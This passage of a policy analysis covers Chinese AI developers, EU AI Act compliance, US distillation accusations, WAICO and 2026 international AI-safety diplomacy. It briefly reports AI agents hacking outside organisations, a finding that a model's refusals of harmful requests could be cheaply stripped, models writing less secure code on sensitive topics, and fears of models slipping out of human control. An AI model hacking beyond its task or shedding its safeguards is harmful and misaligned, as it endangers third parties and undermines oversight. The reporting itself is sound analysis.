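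Enforcement of the EU AI Act also depends on staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within the EU of the slow pace and thin resources.

### Open weights and the way around the Act

Developers of open models get a partial exemption. If a company publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence, it need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities and its customers, or appoint a representative in the EU. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so developers of the strongest Chinese open models would face the same duties as OpenAI does for a closed model.

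Some weaker models may not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption either. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded licences that restrict use above a certain scale or demand a separate commercial agreement. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 probably doesn't qualify, because it includes a security review for very large companies. Chinese developers increasingly want such terms so that the big cloud companies hosting their models will pay them.

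Most European companies that adapt a Chinese model do not take over its developer's duties. Under the same guidelines, a company that retrains a model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and ordinary customisation takes far less. A German software firm that builds on Qwen can also complain to the AI Office about Alibaba's documentation or security, through a channel the Commission opened for such customers. These complaints could lead to an inspection of a Chinese developer without diplomatic involvement.

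A developer can avoid these obligations by clearly excluding the EU from its model's licence. Responsibility then passes to anyone who brings the model into the EU anyway. Tencent has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences of several of its open Hunyuan models, most likely because of regulation. It loses little by doing so, because its main business is in China and it earns nothing directly from people who download those models. Moonshot or Zhipu would lose more by excluding these markets.

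### No Chinese signature on the code of practice

The easiest way to comply is to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies, and the Commission then focuses on whether the company follows it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

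The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, none of them Chinese. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed, a technology news site, had noted the absence of Chinese companies in 2025. Not signing is legal, and Meta also refused, but a company that does not sign has to prove its compliance some other way. Chinese companies did sign the much vaguer AIIA commitments at home, and three signed the Seoul commitments, so they do not object to signing in general. They may not have signed the EU code because officials can hold a company to it.

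It is not publicly known whether a Chinese developer has sent the AI Office documents or answered its questions in private. The first public enforcement cases concern two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission is investigating them because their agents hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Starting with them is sensible for a small unit, but it means nobody yet knows how Alibaba or DeepSeek would react to a formal demand for access.

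DeepSeek has responded differently to data protection regulators in different countries. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked the company which personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea the following month, DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to local privacy law, suspended new downloads of its app and appointed a local representative. Downloads resumed in late April. Later that year the Italian competition authority opened a case about whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The case ended with the company promising to improve the warnings.

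DeepSeek answered to foreign regulators at least twice, after first denying that one of them had authority over it. The cases concerned privacy and consumer protection, and the remedies required little of the company. None of the regulators asked to see an unreleased model.

Alibaba's cloud business has voluntarily gone further. For years it has obtained outside audits of its information security, including against C5, the German government's criteria for cloud services, because business customers ask for them. This is the clearest sign that commercial demand can lead a Chinese company to adopt foreign standards. But the auditors look at access controls, encryption and backups, and customers who ask for a C5 report are worried about their own data. No comparable certificate covers whether a model helps to make a pathogen, and few customers would think to ask for one.

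That could change if the customers' own regulators pressured them. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026), an article for compliance officers, reports that authorities worry companies may be taking on serious risks unknowingly, since software that looks neutral can contain Chinese models. A bank that has to account for its suppliers might prefer a developer with an outside evaluation, such as the one DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI.

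### The accusation of copying

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the American companies' terms of use forbid customers from building competing models this way. The companies also do not offer their services in China.

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had circumvented its access restrictions to collect its models' output, according to the legal forum Just Security. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google described one attack that used 100,000 queries. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, issued a memo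 about "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). He promised to share intelligence with American developers and argued that models built this way might prove unreliable. A commentary in Lawfare expressed doubt that the plan would frighten anyone in China.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September, is the most detailed official account. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. By their account, the companies spread requests over many providers, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and hid their locations by using resellers known as "transfer stations". Some tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning,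 which is more useful for training than the finished answers.

The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", but the volumes alone don't establish that. The agencies cite billions of tokens (the word fragments models process), while DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, so the copied material would be a tiny fraction of the total. It could still matter a great deal, because the last stages of training use far less data and determine much of how well a model reasons. Only the developers could find out how much weaker R1 or Kimi K3 would be without it.

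If the accusations are even partly true, they give Chinese companies a strong reason to keep inspectors away from their training data. The European Commission's template for the public training summary has a section on synthetic data, including data from distillation, where companies must name the models that produced it. A company that had trained on Claude's answers would have to disclose this, leave it out and risk a fine, or stay out of Europe. Companies that release their models with open weights must also publish the summary.

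US chip controls raise the same difficulty. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, for instance in data centres in third countries (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Washington had previously treated such use as a gap in its controls. An EU inspector who asked where a company trained its latest model might now uncover a violation, and the company could not be sure that the EU would keep the answer confidential.

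### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a fifty-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation had taken seven months and centred on three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the chairmen's account of each:

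- *Airbnb* runs customised Qwen models on American servers. An assistant handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- *Anysphere*, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model Composer 2 on one of Moonshot's. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.
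- *DoorDash* had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least 5,000 dollars in computing costs.

The committees do not appear to accuse any of the three of breaking the law. They present five findings. Chinese open models are already widespread in the American economy and hard to track. Companies choose them for their price, adaptability and performance, and in the latest independent ranking the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Much of China's progress relies on American models, and American firms also sell training data to Chinese laboratories, reportedly for about $500 million a year. Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent. Finally, the risks are growing as the models improve.

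The evidence for the last finding is strongest on safety. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive subjects. They also cite an assessment by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an American developer that Zhipu's newest open model can build complete cyber exploits by itself. Someone could cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated 4,400 dollars. In their foreword to the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen also mention a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Such attacks could make Beijing more cautious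 about open weights, but the Commerce Ministry's lenient draft on publishing them appeared on 16 October, after the break-ins.

The comparison with Huawei, whose equipment Congress paid 5 billion dollars to remove from American networks, is less convincing. The chairmen warn that companies could need months to replace an embedded model, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) relays a warning that it could take several years and billions in public money. DoorDash told the committees that it might need up to six months to replace one embedded model but could move most other uses almost immediately. Finding the models is probably harder than replacing them, since anyone can alter and rename them.

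The twelve recommendations include an American programme for open models, a standard for recording a model's origin and a list of the AI components in each product. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and, subject to a narrow waiver procedure, from federal systems and contract work. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. These are proposals, though a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was already moving through Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

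The most discouraging part of the proposed ban for Chinese developers is that it depends on where a model comes from, so a company with a strict safety policy would face the same exclusion as one with none. The three cases also suggest that American customers exert little pressure on the developers. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. They downloaded the weights and ran them on servers they chose, so they had no supplier on whom they could impose conditions.

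### Bans, sanctions and Beijing's reply

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security made public an order, dated 24 July, telling civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The reasons included data flowing to servers in China, possible malware and the general risk to government systems (Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) adds that the order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, and that agencies can ask for exceptions. The worry about data is reasonable for DeepSeek's own app, but it makes less sense for model weights running on an American server that DeepSeek can't access.

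On 19 October Washington also sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft of Google's trade secrets. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January, had founded one of them. The other four were the investment firm MiraclePlus and its funds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. None of the five is a leading model developer, and the September advisory on distillation warned American companies but imposed no penalty. Zhipu's placement on the Entity List in January 2025 therefore remains a heavier burden than the October sanctions.

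China's Commerce Ministry responded to both measures on 20 October. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), a spokesperson called the order on federal agencies discriminatory and a typical case of "overstretching the concept of national security". The spokesperson said Chinese companies owed their progress to basic research and sustained investment, and served users worldwide "while abiding by the laws of host countries". The ministry threatened unspecified "necessary measures" but asked Washington to make good use of the two governments' AI dialogue.

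The remark about host countries' laws matters for Europe, because it gives a Chinese company political cover to comply with the AI Act. Obeying local law abroad is ordinary business, and Beijing would not have to concede anything about treaties. The main foreign measures differ a great deal in what a developer can do about them:

| Measure | What triggers it | What a careful developer gains |
|---|---|---|
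| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Computing power or abilities, whatever the company's nationality | Continued access to the market |
| US order against DeepSeek | The company itself | Nothing obvious; agencies can request exceptions |
| Ban proposed in the House report | Chinese origin | Nothing, apart from rare waivers |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities | Nothing |
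| US sanctions over trade secrets | Links to a convicted engineer | Nothing |

A company gains little from admitting inspectors if the outcome is the same whatever they find, and inspection lets them see its chips and training data. American measures therefore weaken the commercial case for inspection, at least by Americans, but they have not ended companies' interest in outside testing. DeepSeek published its risk policy six weeks after the federal ban became public, and Concordia AI's unflattering evaluation appeared in between. However, DeepSeek chose the terms of both, and no American official took part in either.

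Beijing could also cite American treatment of Chinese companies to oppose European rules. If the AI Office demanded Alibaba's training data while Washington was accusing the company of theft, China's Commerce Ministry could call the demand a trade barrier disguised as safety, and some Chinese companies would probably welcome that. The argument would be weak as long as the Commission applies the same law to OpenAI and Anthropic, which it investigated first. It would become stronger if EU governments followed the American practice of excluding models by nationality, because a Chinese developer that had paid for compliance would then lose the market anyway.

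## Beijing's answers in 2026 to proposals for international limits and testing

A Chinese developer can comply with European law without any change in Beijing's foreign policy. In 2026, however, several prominent people proposed limits and tests that would eventually need the Chinese government's agreement. Over the same months, China launched its own international AI organisation, with quite different tasks.

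### What WAICO can require of its members

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, although Caixin Global (2026) notes that the organisation operates outside the UN system.

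WAICO's founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya. Eight more countries soon joined, among them Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Five of the eight signed on 31 July in the presence of an assistant foreign minister (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The 37 members include neither the United States nor any European Union country. China is the only member with companies near the technical frontier, so any WAICO inspections of leading developers would be of Chinese companies.

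Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, went through the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) article by article. None of the functions he lists involves inspecting developers, demanding documents or punishing anyone. Under Article 3, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is to match supply with demand among its members, help them build AI capacity, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also to encourage joint work on open-source AI and cooperate with the UN and other organisations. Members undertake to address risks together, but the only specific duty he mentions is paying the annual contribution, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

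WAICO's voting rules are a little tougher than one might expect from Beijing, whose 2023 initiative asked for decisions by consensus. The Council, on which all members sit, must try for consensus first, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If all 37 ratify, 25 would make a quorum, and 17 votes could be enough to overrule everyone else present, including China. The organisation can start work after three ratifications. China's legislature gave its approval on 6 November, and Magliveras worries that if few others follow, a body meant to be global could end up as an arrangement between two or three states.

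Magliveras thinks WAICO could later produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. That is possible, since members may coordinate "governance rules", but no member is known to have proposed this. He also notes that the UN's two new AI bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue that first met in July 2026, can't produce binding law. Chinese officials call the UN the main channel for AI governance, but nobody is currently negotiating an AI treaty there.

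Article 9 allows WAICO to accept money from corporations if the Council agrees and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes, and to earn revenue from joint projects. Alibaba or Huawei could therefore help fund a body whose members are also their customers, though there is no sign yet that either has done so.

### Xi's speech: open source and loss of control

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next day, his first appearance there in person. The official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), contains four "observations". In the first, on growth, he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, on risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. There he also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase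 the Commerce Ministry used in October against the American order on DeepSeek.

Near the end, Xi returned to the dangers, calling for "precise and effective" oversight and asking countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, believes this was the first time Xi was known to have spoken of loss of control over AI in particular. He had used the term in January, at a Politburo study session, to refer to future technologies in general.

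It is less clear what Xi meant. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati points to an essay that focused more on preserving human judgement and power than on a superintelligent machine. The Communist Party's leading theory journal published it the day before the speech. But she also notes that Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks the passage's prominence matters, because leaders used to mention safety briefly and late in their speeches. Webster adds that the disasters safety researchers fear would surely count as loss of control, whatever else Xi had in mind.

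Xi did not connect his two themes or indicate where openness would have to stop. He made three concrete pledges, all to developing countries: 5,000 places in training programmes over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not offer these countries help with testing models.

### Free models as the benefit of membership

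Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier. In both cases, Beijing created an institution to supply something developing countries lack before anyone else offered it. The bank supplies loans. Cheung and Wang argue that WAICO's main benefit is access to models, which Chinese companies have already provided by publishing the models' weights.

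This is Cheung and Wang's interpretation, not a term of the agreement. Its weakness is that weights on Hugging Face are free to everyone, so a ministry in Nairobi can download Qwen whether or not Kenya belongs to WAICO. Membership could add the things that make the model useful to a country with few engineers, such as training, contacts with Chinese suppliers, data centres and perhaps easier export licences, which the Commerce Ministry has promised to members. The free models are better understood as the reason a poorer country would want the rest of the package.

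The companies benefit at that second stage, when a government that already uses their models needs computers, chips and support. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the same forum, calls WAICO a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. She sees a rare chance for Beijing to make others depend on it while cheap American open models are scarce. She doubts that the organisation will succeed until a broader range of countries joins, because China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have done poorly.

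Beijing also gains from open source. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, describes how Beijing presents open source and "inclusive AI" as an argument for its own vision of global governance. The argument depends on products that private companies pay to develop. If Moonshot and Alibaba stopped publishing their best models, Chinese diplomats would have much less to show Indonesia or Ethiopia.

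That gives the government its own reason to resist an international limit on publishing weights, separate from any lobbying by companies. Under a ban on publishing models able to carry out a complete cyberattack, for example, the United States would lose little because its strongest developers keep their weights private, while China would have to offer its partners second-best models or access through an API that Beijing could cut off.

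WAICO's members could still develop an interest in testing. They will run hospitals, tax offices and banks on models they did not help build, and a serious attack on one of them would make testing urgent. The agreement leaves room for this, since members promise to address risks together and the Council can create subsidiary bodies. But Beijing currently stresses other things, such as "capacity-building", which Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of on 26 October when he invited more countries to join WAICO (People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026)).

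### What others asked China to accept

Between September and the end of November, Beijing faced four proposals for limits or independent checks. Each would have been awkward for the Chinese government in a different way.

| Proposal | Addressed to | Main request | Difficulty for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, September | AI companies, then democratic governments, then China | Evaluators inside companies, later agreements on testing, dangerous uses and pace | China joins last |
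| Paris Call, 9 November | Governments and companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents | Founders acted outside the UN |
| António Guterres, 23 November | All countries | A global framework within a year, with independent oversight | The oversight |
| OpenAI, 30 November | AI developers | Agreed limits on capability, with safeguards before passing each one | An American company proposes the yardstick |

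#### Amodei's plan and the Foreign Ministry's reply

According to Carr's summary, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed starting with independent evaluators working inside AI companies. Regulation would follow, then government-backed coordination among democratic states, and finally global agreements with China.

Beijing had objected to "exclusive groups" in AI since 2023, and Amodei's third step would create one. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. An official in Beijing who read both documents could reasonably conclude that the agreements with China would come after the United States had secured its lead.

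On 15 September a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about calls by American technology leaders to slow AI down. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), which does not mention Amodei, reports Guo's answer. Guo agreed that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards against AI "getting out of control", but said that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone. He wanted a global framework built on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown or evaluators inside companies.

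Guo cited the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the authorities had published the day before, as evidence that China takes the risks seriously. According to Carr, officials recommend continual safety evaluations, safeguards that depend on the level of risk, human control and emergency intervention. They also have a separate procedure for risks from AI agents. In an interview for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, says the 2024 version dealt with risks in the technology and its uses, the second added social effects such as lost jobs, and the third puts more weight on agents, robots and the safety of open-source models.

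Wen says the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. He also expects companies that follow it to win users' trust, which would give them a modest commercial reason to comply. Carr thinks Chinese rules already perform some of the functions of Amodei's embedded evaluators, but such an evaluator would also see models that a company never releases, and would not work for the company or for a ministry. The framework covers most of the dangers Amodei has in mind but does not provide for an independent evaluator.

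No Chinese company seems to have answered Amodei in public. The closest thing to an industry view came from experts in state media, who called the American slowdown debate a way to contain China.

#### The Paris Call

On 9 November six governments, including those of France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so the call is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which had a due date. Neither China nor the United States signed.

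There is no report that a Chinese company signed, but one may have, because the best-known names account for only some of the ten signatories. If none did, that contrasts with 2024 and early 2025, when Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had all joined a list that committed them to more. They had signed in Seoul without publishing the framework they promised, so they had little to gain from another promise that journalists would compare with the first. It is also unknown whether the French government invited them.

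Beijing also does not appear to have commented on the Paris Call. On 16 November the spokesperson Mao Ning said that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed, exclusive" small circles, Yicai reported, but she was answering a question about whether a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries would affect the coming summit with Trump. Her words could also apply to the Paris Call, but the United States did not join it, and Beijing usually reserves this language for groups led by Washington.

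#### Guterres and OpenAI

On 23 November, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This ought to suit Beijing better than any of the other proposals, because it comes from the UN and Xi had called in July for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date".

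It is unclear how Beijing has responded to Guterres directly, but the two would probably disagree over who should carry out the tests, which China's 2023 initiative left open. China could probably accept his call if he means an international body that reports on what governments say they are doing. If he means evaluators who can ask for an unreleased model, the call goes well beyond anything Beijing or, for now, Washington has endorsed.

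On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

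Open weights would make this limit unusually easy to check for Chinese models. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the words of a text, so anyone who has downloaded a DeepSeek or Qwen model can measure it without asking the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give outsiders access to measure theirs. Chinese developers behind the frontier could also keep improving their models before the limit affected them. But they would be accepting a measure that an American competitor had chosen, and outsiders could not check unreleased models in either country without the developer's help.

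DeepSeek published its risk policy three days after OpenAI's proposal, but the policy was probably not a reply. DeepSeek had already commissioned Concordia AI's evaluation by then, and the policy's tiers change with rivals' models, whereas OpenAI wants one limit for everyone.

### The Qiushi essay

In November Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published the strongest Chinese statement of the autumn, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that the most advanced models are already showing signs of slipping out of human control, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, might put humanity's survival at risk. Matt Sheehan said in comments that appeared in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that he knew of no stronger language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

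The essay is much closer to the fears of Western safety researchers than the one Arcesati described in July. An essay in a theory journal does not bind a ministry, but Qiushi's editors would be unlikely to print such claims if the leadership found them foolish. The essay also weakens one explanation of Beijing's reserve about foreign testers, that Chinese officials do not believe in the dangers the testers would look for. At least some influential people evidently do, so Beijing must have other reasons.

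Lu offers a commercial explanation for the change in tone. When Chinese models lagged, officials saw model safety as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Chinese leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign audiences' concerns, particularly in markets where AI adoption will affect global competition. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". A simpler possible explanation is that officials have more to fear now that Chinese companies have built models that can find and exploit security flaws.

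### The Xi–Trump meetings

Beijing has been most willing to address AI risk in talks with Washington. Xi and Trump met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time.

In Beijing in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, the first under the Trump administration. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that the first session would cover the risks of frontier models and tensions between the two countries. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was getting ahead, especially after the launch of WAICO. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, urged both sides to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development, though it expected no treaty.

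After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, and the new dialogue was to hold its next exchange by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

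In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked China and the United States to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In that account, Trump refers to "super intelligence" and Xi to AI, so the agreed vocabulary is not yet widely used.

The most specific result reported from the Shenzhen meeting comes from the American side. In a television interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. Xinhua's summary includes Xi's general phrase about human control but does not mention the military.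 Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. If Bessent's version is accurate, it extends the November 2024 understanding between Xi and Biden from nuclear weapons to major military action in general. Neither agreement has a known means of verification.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting an agreement on AI safety guardrails. Neither Xinhua's summary nor Bessent's interview mentions such a term, so it may only be a journalist's label for the same general statements.

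Bilateral talks do not fit easily with Beijing's insistence on the UN. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue marked a shift towards the American approach, Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel but that China was also willing to talk to Washington, which he called an important way to promote AI for good (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). The Carnegie Endowment noted similar flexibility in 2025, describing China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes mainly as a way to represent the country in conversations outside the UN. Beijing therefore seems ready to discuss frontier risks in almost any setting, provided that it takes part as an equal and no country has to open its laboratories to outsiders.

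Beijing also faced little risk of an ambitious American counter-offer. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi could therefore appear the more responsible leader without saying what he would accept in a binding agreement. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who thought Xi had gained more from the year's summits than Trump had.

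Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remain open. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Company interests, sovereignty and rivalry

Beijing would probably have given most of the same answers even if its companies had wanted something else. The Foreign Ministry asked for UN leadership, consensus and respect for sovereignty in October 2023, more than a year before Chinese companies saw from DeepSeek's R1 how much they could gain from open weights. It repeated these points almost unchanged in September 2026.

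The reply to Amodei is also hard to explain by commercial motives alone. The first steps he proposed would have placed evaluators in companies and put new rules on American developers, possibly slowing them down, before anyone asked China for anything. That would have given Chinese companies time to catch up. In June Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year (ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*), and slower American progress would have made that easier. A ministry that cared mainly about helping its companies might have warmly encouraged the Americans to go ahead. Guo instead said that no single country or enterprise could solve the problem, as one would expect from a government more concerned with who writes the rules. He may also have feared that praise for American restraint would invite demands for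 Chinese restraint.

Rivalry with the United States explains much of the rest of Beijing's position. In one interview, Bessent praised the military agreement and called a technological lead for American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials who hear both have good reason to suspect that an inspector would report to a competitor.

Company interests are easier to see in what Beijing offers than in what it refuses. WAICO's tasks of matching suppliers with buyers and building open-source ecosystems fit the commercial interests of companies such as Alibaba, and companies may help to finance the organisation. Even here, the evidence of company influence is indirect. The premier proposed WAICO, and no document shows a company asking for it. The state's own wish for influence in developing countries would explain the benefits for Chinese business just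 as well.

The companies' silence on the proposals is hard to interpret. The Foreign Ministry handles foreign policy, and an executive who publicly welcomed foreign evaluators while Beijing was avoiding the subject would be taking a risk for little reward. But Zhipu's Zhang Peng backed a ban on superintelligence without visible consequences, and DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation, so a Chinese company that wanted independent testing could probably have said so in the autumn of 2026, at least in general terms.
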